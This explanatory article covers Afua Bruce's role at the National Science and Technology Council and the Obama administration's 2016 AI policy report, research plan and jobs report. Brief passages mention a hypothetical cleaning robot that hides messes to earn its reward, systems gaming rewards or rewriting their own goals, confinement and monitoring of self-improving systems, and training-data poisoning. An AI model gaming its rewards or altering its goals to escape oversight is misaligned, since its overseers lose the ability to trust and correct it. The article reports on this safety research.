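# Afua Bruce at the National Science and Technology Council and the Obama administration's 2016 AI policy

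## What the National Science and Technology Council does, and what Bruce did there

Afua Bruce is an American computer engineer who was executive director of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) from 2015 to 2017. The NSTC is the White House body through which US federal agencies coordinate their science and technology policy. Before joining it, Bruce earned a computer engineering degree at Purdue University, worked as a software engineer at IBM, earned an MBA at the University of Michigan and held several posts at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), managing strategy and technical projects, according to *Afua Bruce*, a biography from New America, the Washington think tank that later employed Bruce. After the White House, Bruce directed engineering for New America's Public Interest Technology program. By February 2021, Bruce was chief program officer of DataKind, which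 matches volunteer data scientists with social-sector organisations, according to a Code for America interview from that month, *Carrying a Legacy, Leading the Field*. Bruce has since founded ANB Advisory Group, a consulting firm that advises organisations that build, use or fund data and technology, according to Michigan Ross' alumni profile *Afua Bruce*.

Bruce's time at the National Science and Technology Council overlapped with the months when the Obama administration set out its policy on artificial intelligence. In October 2016 the council published the policy report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion plan for federally funded research. Bruce's name appears in the front pages of the policy report, and at least one later bibliography credits Bruce as one of its two authors. Whether that credit is right depends on how the council produces its documents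 and what its executive director does.

### The office and the council

The council works out of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). For much of the twentieth century, presidents took scientific advice from boards that their successors could dissolve, and President Nixon abolished the arrangement. Congress responded with a 1976 law that created OSTP inside the Executive Office of the President (Blevins, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, 2023). The president nominates the office's director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The office is small, with an appropriation of about $5.5 million in fiscal year 2017. Towards the end of the Obama years, about two thirds of its staff were on loan from agencies and universities or held fellowships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017).

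President Clinton established the NSTC on 23 November 1993 through Executive Order 12881, with the heads of departments and agencies and some presidential advisers as members. Congress has since assigned it duties by statute, such as overseeing the national nanotechnology programme and coordinating federal work on ocean acidification.

The president formally chairs the council, and the vice president or the assistant to the president for science and technology chairs it in the president's absence. But the Congressional Research Service found that the council rarely meets with the president or cabinet-level officials present. OSTP staff and officials on loan do its work with agency staff. John Holdren was both OSTP director and assistant to the president throughout the Obama administration. The second title made him responsible for managing the council, and the policy report names him as the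 council's chair.

In 2016 the council had five committees, which the White House listed as Environment, Natural Resources, and Sustainability; Homeland and National Security; Science; Science, Technology, Engineering, and Math Education; and Technology. Beneath them were subcommittees, interagency working groups and task forces, staffed mostly by officials well below cabinet rank. According to the White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology*, that committee had eleven such groups, covering subjects that included nanotechnology, tissue engineering, data science, technology for ageing adults and, from May 2016, machine learning and artificial intelligence. The Obama administration told congressional researchers in 2012 that the committees met two or three times a year and the subcommittees at least quarterly.

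### How agencies produce a document together

The council's main committees and the groups below them start with charters that define their purpose and scope. The council sets up the main committees by its own action, according to a later National Science and Technology Council charter. The charter of the Select Committee on AI, which the council created after Bruce had left, limits that committee to advising and assisting the council and lists the technologies it may take up, from computer vision to robotics. A charter can also have an end date. The AI subcommittee's charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017 and gave the group seven functions, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Garris, one of the subcommittee's co-chairs.

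OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of the council's committees, subcommittees and working groups, as Blevins notes, often with an agency official. This keeps the White House involved in the work and gives an agency with technical staff a stake in it. In 2016 the co-chairs for AI were Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the chief technology officer, was executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices had seats.

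The group then writes a draft. For the policy report, this took from May to September 2016, according to Garris. The draft also has to go through clearance, in which the agencies read it and request changes. These requests often conflict, and somebody has to choose among them.

Dean Ball, who organised the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan at OSTP in 2025, described this stage in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said that every agency sends comments, some useful and some in conflict with what another agency wants, and the person who "holds the pen" decides what to do with them. Ball was talking about a different administration and a document whose writing OSTP itself led, so his account is only indirect evidence for 2016. But the interviewer recalled that Thomas Kalil, a senior OSTP official under Obama, kept a list of working principles on a whiteboard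 that included a similar maxim, "Own the paper". Kalil also chaired the Committee on Technology, the parent committee of the AI subcommittee.

When the agencies have finished a text, it goes to the parent committee. The Committee on Technology reviewed the AI policy report and agreed with its contents, according to the cover letter. The report was published under the council's name on 12 October 2016. Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the letter.

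Most of the council's publications in these years had nothing to do with AI. The council exists for problems like space weather. Eruptions on the sun can disrupt satellites, radio and power grids, and the agencies that forecast them are not the ones that look after the equipment at risk. In 2015 the council published a National Space Weather Strategy together with an action plan; both appear in the White House's *NSTC Documents & Reports*. An organisation chart from the National Science and Technology Council (2016) includes a standing subcommittee on the subject under the environment committee. Other groups reported in the same period on mapping the microbiome, the science of wildland fires and a method of screening for critical minerals.

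### What the council cannot do

None of this gives the council power over anyone. The 1993 order directs it to coordinate policymaking, keep decisions consistent with the president's goals, help carry the president's agenda across the government, see that agencies consider science and technology in their programmes, and further international cooperation. These functions do not include making regulations. The OSTP director also has no direct authority over federal agencies or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, according to the 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. If an NSTC report recommends a new rule for drones, only an agency with the legal power to write that rule can issue it.

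Money works in much the same way. The Congressional Research Service divides OSTP's part in the federal budget into four stages:

1. OSTP and OMB set priorities in a joint memorandum. Interagency working groups feed into this stage by settling which agency will do what.
2. Agencies prepare their budgets. OSTP advises them, but does not review the finished proposals before they go to OMB.
3. Agencies negotiate with OMB, and OSTP helps to check that the proposals fit the administration's plans.
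4. OSTP advises on the quality of the proposals. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices.

The memorandum is still the main tool. Michael Kratsios, the current OSTP director, told an audience at the Milken Institute (2026) that it guides how agencies budget roughly $200 billion a year for research and development. That gives it real influence, but only as far as OMB and the agencies go along with it.

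The council has no appropriation of its own. Participating agencies lent it staff and contributed $18.1 million in fiscal year 2015 for it to coordinate programmes that several of them shared.

The council once came closer to giving orders. Under Clinton it issued six "presidential review directives", which gathered information and options for the president, who then issued eight directives that set new policy. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2017 that the council had issued nothing equivalent since. Some science-policy experts wanted to revive the practice, arguing that science is left in a supporting role when the council only contributes to other bodies' documents. Some also wanted the NSTC to have the same authority as the National Security Council. Both proposals are good evidence that the NSTC's authority was limited when Bruce worked there.

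### The executive director's job

Official descriptions of the post give little detail. Alondra Nelson, then a deputy director of OSTP, told Kearney (2021), in *Science and technology now sit in the center of every policy*, that the public knows too little about the council as a whole, and its staff are even less well known. *National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) Committees*, a page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the executive director as the contact for the council's work. In the Code for America interview, Bruce summarizes the job only as "directing federal interagency coordination".

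The fullest account comes from the Office of Science and Technology Policy's job advertisement, *Deputy Executive Director of the National Science and Technology Council*. The deputy manages the council's daily activities, tracks every assignment and deadline, gets documents through interagency clearance, and makes sure that the executive director and the members have the briefings they need. The deputy also helps develop the procedures agencies use to coordinate and make decisions. This suggests that the executive director is responsible for running the whole system. However, the advertisement dates from the Biden administration, and the division of labour may have been different in 2016.

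According to Bruce's biography at New America, Bruce oversaw "100 different Federal inter-agency working groups" across the five committees' subjects while in the White House post. The figure is round, and the biography gives no breakdown. It is plausible if "working groups" includes subcommittees and task forces, and probably also the smaller groups under some subcommittees, since the Committee on Technology had only eleven groups directly below it.

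The Congressional Research Service found that agencies had assigned 21 people to the council's staff in fiscal year 2015, or about one for every five groups. Nobody overseeing about a hundred groups, on subjects from the Arctic to cybersecurity, could have directed the substance of their work. The oversight more likely consisted of keeping them all to a common procedure and timetable, which was still a considerable job.

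Other people made the decisions about substance. Holdren managed the council and signed its AI report. Kalil's committee could have declined to concur. Felten and Garris led the group that wrote the text, and the agencies could object to it.

A line of authority may also have bypassed the council's staff. Felten and Lyons both worked for the chief technology officer, and Holdren had told Congress in March 2014 that the chief technology officer did not report to the OSTP director. If that was still true in 2016, two of the AI subcommittee's three officers answered to Smith, which would help explain why Smith and Holdren both signed the letter.

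### Who wrote the policy report

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* has no author line, but a bibliography on a Syracuse University website cites it as Holdren and Bruce (2016). A page in the report headed with the council's name lists Holdren as chair and Bruce, under "Staff", as executive director. The officers of the AI subcommittee are listed below them under a separate heading. Whoever compiled the bibliography entry most likely took the first two names on that page for the authors.

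According to the cover letter, however, the AI subcommittee developed the report. The acknowledgments thank staff from OSTP, other White House offices and the agencies, without naming anyone. Garris also attributes the policy report to the subcommittee, and attributes the research plan to a separate task force whose member list does not include Bruce.

The listing is good evidence that Bruce held the post when the report came out, and that the report came from the organisation whose staff work Bruce ran. It does not show whether Bruce wrote any of the report, chose its recommendations or led the administration's thinking on AI. An executive director who oversaw clearance would have had occasion to read and comment on the drafts, and may have done a good deal to get twenty agencies to agree on a text within five months.

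Neither Bruce nor any colleague appears to have published an account of what Bruce did on the AI reports. The Code for America interview covers Bruce's White House years in part of one sentence and does not mention the reports. Garris's slides cover the subcommittee's charter, membership, public events and reports but do not mention Bruce. Until such an account turns up, it is safer to cite the council as a corporate author.

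## The October 2016 report on the future of artificial intelligence

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* covers the state of AI in 2016, its possible uses in government, the regulation of products that contain it, and the ways it could go wrong. A short passage near the beginning, which has aged worse than the rest of the report, explains why the prospect of machines more intelligent than people should barely affect policy. The report ends with 23 recommendations.

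### How the subcommittee gathered its evidence

Besides writing the report, the AI subcommittee was to track the state of the art, watch for technical milestones, share good practice across the government and advise on research priorities. Ed Felten and Michael Garris co-chaired the subcommittee, whose members included officials from the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Department of Labor, the Social Security Administration and the US Agency for International Development.

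The White House first planned four public workshops, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), but there were eventually five. The announcement, preserved in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, promised that the workshops would feed into a public report later that year.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
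|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
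| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The organisers invited critics as well as enthusiasts. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Seattle speakers included Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who would criticise the field in print that October. Wright and Hager (2016) recorded in *White House OSTP Report* that one of the two Washington keynotes was on AI in criminal justice.

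In June OSTP also published a Request for Information, a public notice in which an agency invites anyone to answer its questions in writing. It received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them in full that September in *Public Input and Next Steps Future Artificial Intelligence*.

The respondents disagreed sharply about the long-term dangers of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very advanced AI, reprinted a selection of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics for keeping powerful systems under control. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI misunderstood what AI is, and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center wanted doomsday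 scenarios kept to novels and debate clubs. The subcommittee found more agreement on regulation, as most commenters thought broad rules for AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time. However, the respondents were self-selected, and many had a professional stake in the field.

### The rule for regulation

The subcommittee did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator. It proposed a way for existing regulators to think about a product that contains AI:

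1. Ask which risks the AI reduces as well as which it adds.
2. If an existing set of rules covers a risk, start by asking whether those rules already deal with it adequately.
3. If they do not, adapt them.
4. If the change would raise costs or slow down useful inventions, look for a cheaper version that protects the public equally well.

The report's worked example is the Department of Transportation, whose National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates cars and whose Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Self-driving cars could remove a large risk, since driver error contributes to tens of thousands of deaths a year on American roads. They also add a risk, because nobody can write down the whole task of driving. For example, software that always obeys traffic law will not cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, as a good driver would. Such cases are rare, but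 human drivers kill only about one person for every 100 million miles travelled, so a machine has to handle a great many rare cases correctly to be as safe.

This is hard to prove by testing. If a fleet caused deaths at the human rate, its chance of covering *N* miles without one would be about e^(−*N*/100 million), which falls to 5 per cent only at around 300 million miles. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so records of them would help, but the National Science and Technology Council noted that the car industry, unlike commercial aviation, had no system for sharing them. It therefore recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry on sharing data.

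The highway agency could already recall unsafe vehicles and set safety standards. In September 2016 the department added a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. It also listed the agency's existing tools, such as limited exemptions for unusual designs, and new powers it might ask for.

Drone regulation followed the same method and was further along. A rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 let licensed operators fly drones under 55 pounds for non-recreational purposes, in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight and not over people. The aviation agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe flying built up. It had not yet announced how it would develop rules for fully autonomous flight.

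### Fairness and safety

The report discusses fairness as a concern when AI makes or informs decisions about people. Its main example is criminal justice, where some judges used commercial software to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

The subcommittee used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show that a model can disadvantage a small group even when its programmers are not prejudiced and its data represents the population perfectly. Suppose a company trains a model to detect false names. Invented names tend to be unusual, so the model learns to treat a first name that appears only once in the data as probably false. This works well for most people. But if a small ethnic group has its own first names, more of those names will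 appear only once because the group is small, and the model will reject more of its members.

The report's discussion of safety concerns AI that controls physical equipment. Such a system is difficult to move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where it will encounter things its designers did not anticipate. The subcommittee relied on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that uses a hypothetical cleaning robot to illustrate safety problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or cover up a mess because its designers reward it for seeing none. It might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use cleaning methods in an office that it learned on a factory floor. The remaining problem is how to supervise the robot when people can check its work only occasionally.

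The subcommittee considered the two subjects technically related because both require engineers to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that justifies other people's confidence. In the report's most notorious case, a photo-captioning model labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, although tests had shown high accuracy across all photos. Like the self-driving car, the model performed well on average but had a rare and serious failure. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended making a long list of possible bad outcomes and testing for each one. That works only for outcomes somebody has thought of, which is why the subcommittee also wanted the AI field to learn from older safety-critical fields such as aviation and bridge building.

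### The recommendations that mattered most

Most of the 23 recommendations ask federal bodies to do something, though a few address industry, universities or professional societies. These five would have changed the most if their addressees had acted on them:

- Regulatory agencies should have technical experts at senior level when they set policy for products that contain AI. The whole approach to regulation depends on this, since an agency cannot judge whether its rules cover a risk it does not understand.
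- The AI subcommittee should monitor progress in AI, especially milestones, and report regularly to senior officials.
- Federal agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals should take extra care to show, with evidence, that the systems work and are fair.
- Federal agencies that give grants to state and local governments for such systems should review the terms, so that the money buys only systems with sufficiently transparent results and evidence behind them. State and local governments run most American policing and courts, so grant conditions gave Washington a hold that it otherwise lacked.
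- The US government as a whole should finish a single policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense already had a 2012 directive that required senior officials to approve certain lethal autonomous systems before development and again before use.

The recommendations to agencies are mildly worded, with phrases such as "should explore" and "should consider", and the council could not make agencies follow them. The only recommendation with a deadline is that the Executive Office of the President produce a further report on jobs by the end of 2016. The White House published one on 20 December, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Automation and Economy* (2016).

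### Criticism of the approach

The most thorough criticism came from Oxford, where Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the report with documents from the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*. They praised the workshops and the attention to diversity in the AI workforce, but found no overall view of what AI should do for society. They thought the report left too much to industry, and they compared its plan to fit AI into existing regulation to putting "new round pegs into old square holes".

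The European Parliament's draft proposed an alternative, a European agency for robotics and AI, with a register of smart robots. A defender of the American approach could reply that the two transport agencies already had legal powers, staff and long experience with accidents, while a new regulator would have needed an act of Congress. I find no fault with that argument for cars.

 It is weaker for software that screens job applicants or advises judges, because no equivalent of the aviation agency checks those products before use.

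Cath and colleagues also objected that the report relies on transparency without recommending methods for achieving it. This is only partly fair. The subcommittee described several methods, including feeding a system made-up cases to see how it behaves and publishing details of its design, but did not include any of them in its recommendations.

Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped to organise the workshops, criticised AI research in general. They argued that hospitals and courts already used AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending asthma patients home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them as needing further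 care.

The recommendations on evidence and fairness partly address Crawford and Calo's concern, since a careful check might catch the asthma error. But they do not require anyone to study how predictive policing has affected a neighbourhood after five years, which was closer to what the two wanted.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, was friendlier in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (Bundy, 2017). He recommended the report as a balanced survey but thought it avoided the hardest questions: privacy, autonomous weapons, the speed of job losses, and how a doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis that a machine cannot explain. The council could fairly answer that it had left jobs to a separate report, and Bundy acknowledged that presidential advisers had already covered privacy in 2014, but the council had little to offer on unexplained diagnoses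 beyond more research.

### General AI and superintelligence

Bundy also thought the council was wise to set aside the "Singularity", the idea that machines might improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. The report distinguishes Narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translating or playing Go, from General AI, a "notional future AI system" at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

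In the report's cover letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans' broad intelligence in the next 20 years. In the main text, the Committee on Technology agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive for "at least decades". Its reasons were that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, that decades of attempts to broaden them had achieved little, and that AI researchers had a history of optimism. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

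Other evidence in the report should have made the forecast less confident. The report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. Somebody with that view could call human-level AI by 2036 "very unlikely" only if they thought nearly all of that probability fell between 2036 and 2040. According to a footnote, technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss.

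The committee then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It said that it was prudent to pay some attention to the possibility, but that it should not be the main driver of policy.

### The forecast ten years later

The 20 years run until October 2036, so the forecast has not failed, but "very unlikely" now looks much too strong. The subcommittee asked researchers how the government would recognise that General AI was approaching, and the researchers suggested three kinds of milestone: one system that handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method that replaces several separate ones, and progress on problems such as transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another. Ordinary chatbots now do all of these things, including the report's example of transfer, a model that learns to translate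 English into Spanish and can then quickly pick up Chinese to French, or Russian poetry.

They also do much harder things. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *“Why would you ruin your career?”*, September 2026). Two months later, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins, which had usually required specialised biology models.

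Some of the old gap remains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The best five models answered at least 96 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the 2016 definition. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). "Minimal AGI" sounds like a less demanding standard. Both men work for a company that is trying to build AGI, and may be too optimistic,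 as Simon was.

An outside panel gave later dates, but for a different milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047. This milestone is harder to reach than matching an ordinary person at every cognitive task, because a machine that did so could still fall short of the best tenth of accountants, let alone the best tenth in every such occupation.

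The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, so its dates give the 2016 forecast only limited support.

### Would the policies be the same either way?

The committee's second argument, which depends less on dates, was that the right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. The committee said the best way to prepare for speculative dangers is to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

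This holds up well for technical research. Two of the four topics that Bostrom proposed for long-term safety are also among the cleaning robot's problems: supervising systems that people can rarely check and stopping them from gaming their rewards. Alex Kozak of X, formerly Google X, recommended the same list to companies that wanted safer products. MIRI, which took superintelligence very seriously, called the report "very promising", partly because it backed this kind of research.

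Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, expected AI eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and criticised the report for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful ones, much as governments do with nuclear weapons. The best reply in 2016 was that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, as the Association for the Advancement of AI had told OSTP, and that such a regime would heavily burden ordinary software. Even given this reply, the right policy depends on whether the fears are justified.

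People on the other side of the dispute have assumed the same. While governments were considering a new international agency for AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a commentary objecting that claims of imminent superintelligence were speculative, and that Britain's AI summit had put "safety" ahead of issues such as privacy and labour. There would have been little to object to if the policies were nearly identical either way.

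A weaker version of the committee's argument holds up. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones support the same measures for different reasons. This can be true of some measures, such as testing, without being true of policy as a whole. Long-term concerns also remain even if superintelligence is set aside. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that the White House report treats long-term concerns and General AI as the same thing, whereas "long-term" has since come to include lasting effects on international security and the balance of power.

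The committee's argument also depends on having enough time and warning. President Obama assumed both in an interview with *Wired* that autumn, saying that if benchmarks showed general intelligence coming over three or five decades, later generations could "figure it out". The recommendations on monitoring were meant to provide the warning, though the subcommittee recognized that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. A government with decades to prepare could reasonably wait for the signs before writing rules that only people who expected General AI would want. If Hassabis is even roughly right about the date, General AI now falls within the near term, and the case for waiting no longer applies.

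## The 2016 research plan and the report on jobs

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) accompanied the October policy report and described the AI research that the federal government should fund. In December the White House added a report on jobs from a different set of offices. Later administrations updated the research plan twice, but most of the proposals on jobs depended on Congress and were not adopted.

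### Why the government should pay

On 15 June 2016 the AI subcommittee asked the National Science and Technology Council subcommittee that runs the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme to write the plan. Federal agencies coordinate their computing research through NITRD. Its subcommittee set up a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence services' research agency. The council's cover letter is dated 13 October, one day after the policy report came out. The front pages again list Bruce as the council's executive director.

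Agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. Companies were investing heavily too, so the task force had to explain why public funding was still needed. It used the standard public goods argument that a company paying for basic research cannot keep all the benefits, because its competitors also learn from the results. Companies therefore do too little of it. The task force added that some important uses of AI, such as those in public health or criminal justice, have no large consumer market.

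The plan's evidence was mostly historical. The foundations of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, date from the 1960s and took more than 30 years to produce practical results. Apple's assistant Siri began as a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) project to build software assistants for military commanders. These are good examples, but the task force chose successes and did not count the federal programmes that failed.

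The argument for sustained public research turned out to be wrong about general AI. The task force listed general AI among the long-term goals that needed such research, but private laboratories then built the general-purpose systems of the past few years. The argument is stronger for shared test data and for uses where the main customer is a public agency.

### The seven strategies

The plan has seven strategies, in no order of importance:

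1. **Long-term research.** Agencies should fund work that may take a decade or more to pay off, from better robots and chips to a theory of why machine learning works as well as it does.
2. **Collaboration between people and AI.** Most systems will work with people, so researchers should design for the pair. In one of the plan's examples, an AI system looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes had an error rate of 7.5 per cent and a pathologist 3.5 per cent. Together they got it down to 0.5 per cent.
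3. **Ethical, legal and social implications.** Researchers should find ways to build fairness and legal limits into a system's design. One option is a separate monitoring program that assesses the main system's actions.
4. **Safety and security.** Researchers should find ways to show that a system will behave as intended before people use it widely.
5. **Shared data and test environments.** Progress would suffer if only a few organisations had good training data, so agencies should release more of their own and help others to share theirs safely.
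6. **Standards and benchmarks.** The government should extend work such as the face recognition tests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has supported since 1993.
7. **The research workforce.** Reports described a shortage of AI experts, but no official data existed, so the government should first measure the problem.

The two closing recommendations assigned most of the follow-up to NITRD, which was to develop a framework for coordinating the first six strategies across agencies, and to study the workforce. The task force also suggested that NITRD consider a standing working group on AI. Neither closing recommendation came with funding or a deadline, and the plan left each agency to set its own research agenda within its mission and budget.

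### Safety and systems that change themselves

The fourth strategy starts from four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. They work in environments with too many possible situations to test. Some keep learning without supervision after release, so their later behaviour is hard to predict. Programmers may give the machine a goal that does not match what they want. A system's performance can also depend on its users, who react in different ways.

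The task force wanted research on several partial remedies, including systems that were both accurate and explainable. Doctors need reasons for a diagnosis, but deep learning provides few, and methods with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, are generally less accurate.

AI systems also needed better methods of verification and validation. Verification confirms that a system meets its formal specification, and validation confirms that it meets the user's actual needs. A system built to the wrong specification can pass verification and fail validation, so verification alone won't catch a badly chosen goal. Security was another problem, because an attacker could contaminate the training data or wear a prosthetic to fool a face recognition system.

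The section ends with two sentences on "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. The task force asked for four lines of research:

- architectures that monitor a system and check that its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
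- value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification".

The last item addresses a difficulty with systems that can rewrite their own code. Such a system might also rewrite the part that holds its goals, and then ordinary testing of the old version would reveal little about the new one. A proof would have to cover every change the system could make. The task force did not suggest how to produce one.

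A few paragraphs earlier, the plan also said that systems working alone for long periods may need to diagnose and repair themselves, which requires some of the ability that makes this hard. Replacing a faulty component is a much smaller change than redesigning the whole program, but the plan did not distinguish between them.

The policy report had supported research on long-term risks without basing policy on superintelligence, so the two October documents are consistent. The two sentences were a small commitment, with no agency or budget attached, but they put the problem on an official research agenda, and an agency that wanted to fund such work could cite them.

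### The report on jobs

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) came out on 20 December, a month before President Obama left office. Staff from five White House offices wrote it: OSTP, OMB, the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council. It followed up on the October policy report but was not an NSTC product. The cover text of one archived copy includes the NSTC's name and the October report's title, apparently left over from that report. The front pages do not list Bruce.

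*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* gave a range of 9 to 47 per cent for the share of American jobs under threat over the next decade or two. The high figure came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who had AI experts judge which occupations machines could feasibly take over. The low one came from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), who looked at the tasks within each job. A school bus driver, for example, also looks after children, so a self-driving bus would not replace the whole job. Both figures describe what technology might make possible, not how many people will lose their jobs.

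The Council of Economic Advisers grouped occupations by their median hourly wage in 2010 to see which workers were most exposed to automation. Using Frey and Osborne's estimates, it found that automation was highly probable for 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31 per cent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 per cent of those paying more.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The text presents them as the shares of jobs that would come under pressure from automation, but the chart's axis is labelled "Median Probability of Automation". A median probability of 83 per cent would mean that half of the cases in the group lie at or above that level, not that 83 per cent of jobs are at risk. On either reading, low-paid work is much more exposed. The OECD researchers found the same pattern by education. Among American workers, 44 per cent of those without a high school degree held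 highly automatable jobs, against 1 per cent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

The council's own estimate for self-driving vehicles is easier to check. The council listed the occupations that consist mainly of driving and estimated the share of jobs in each that self-driving technology might replace or substantially change. It based these shares on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology.

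| Occupation | Jobs (2015) | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-service drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
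| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |
| **Total** | **3,724,000** | | **2.2–3.1 million** |

More than half of the total comes from heavy trucks, so it depends largely on the judgement that driving makes up nearly all of a trucker's job. The council did not subtract any new jobs that cheaper transport might create, and it warned that the changes could take years or decades.

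For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, and other businesses created slightly more. That is reassuring about the total number of jobs, but displaced workers typically earned at least 10 per cent less than before, even ten years after losing their jobs.

The report has three broad strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for future jobs, and support workers through the change. The more specific proposals included:

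- a sixfold increase in federal funding for job training, from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, to retrain another 2.5 million people annually;
- 26 weeks of unemployment benefit in every state, and up to 52 more where unemployment was high or rising fast;
- wage insurance that would replace up to half of the lost pay when a displaced worker took a worse-paid job;
- two years of free community college, a higher minimum wage and stronger unions;
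- higher taxes on capital gains, dividends and large estates.

The report on jobs opposed replacing the existing safety net with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, argued that this would mean giving up on keeping people in work, when the real difficulty was matching them with new jobs. The report said the government would need a more aggressive response if AI displaced far more people than earlier technologies had, but it only sketched one.

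Many of the proposals were already Obama administration policy, and the report acknowledged that most would be important even without AI. The proposals therefore depended less on an uncertain forecast, but opponents of Obama's economic policy had no new reason to support them.

### What later administrations kept

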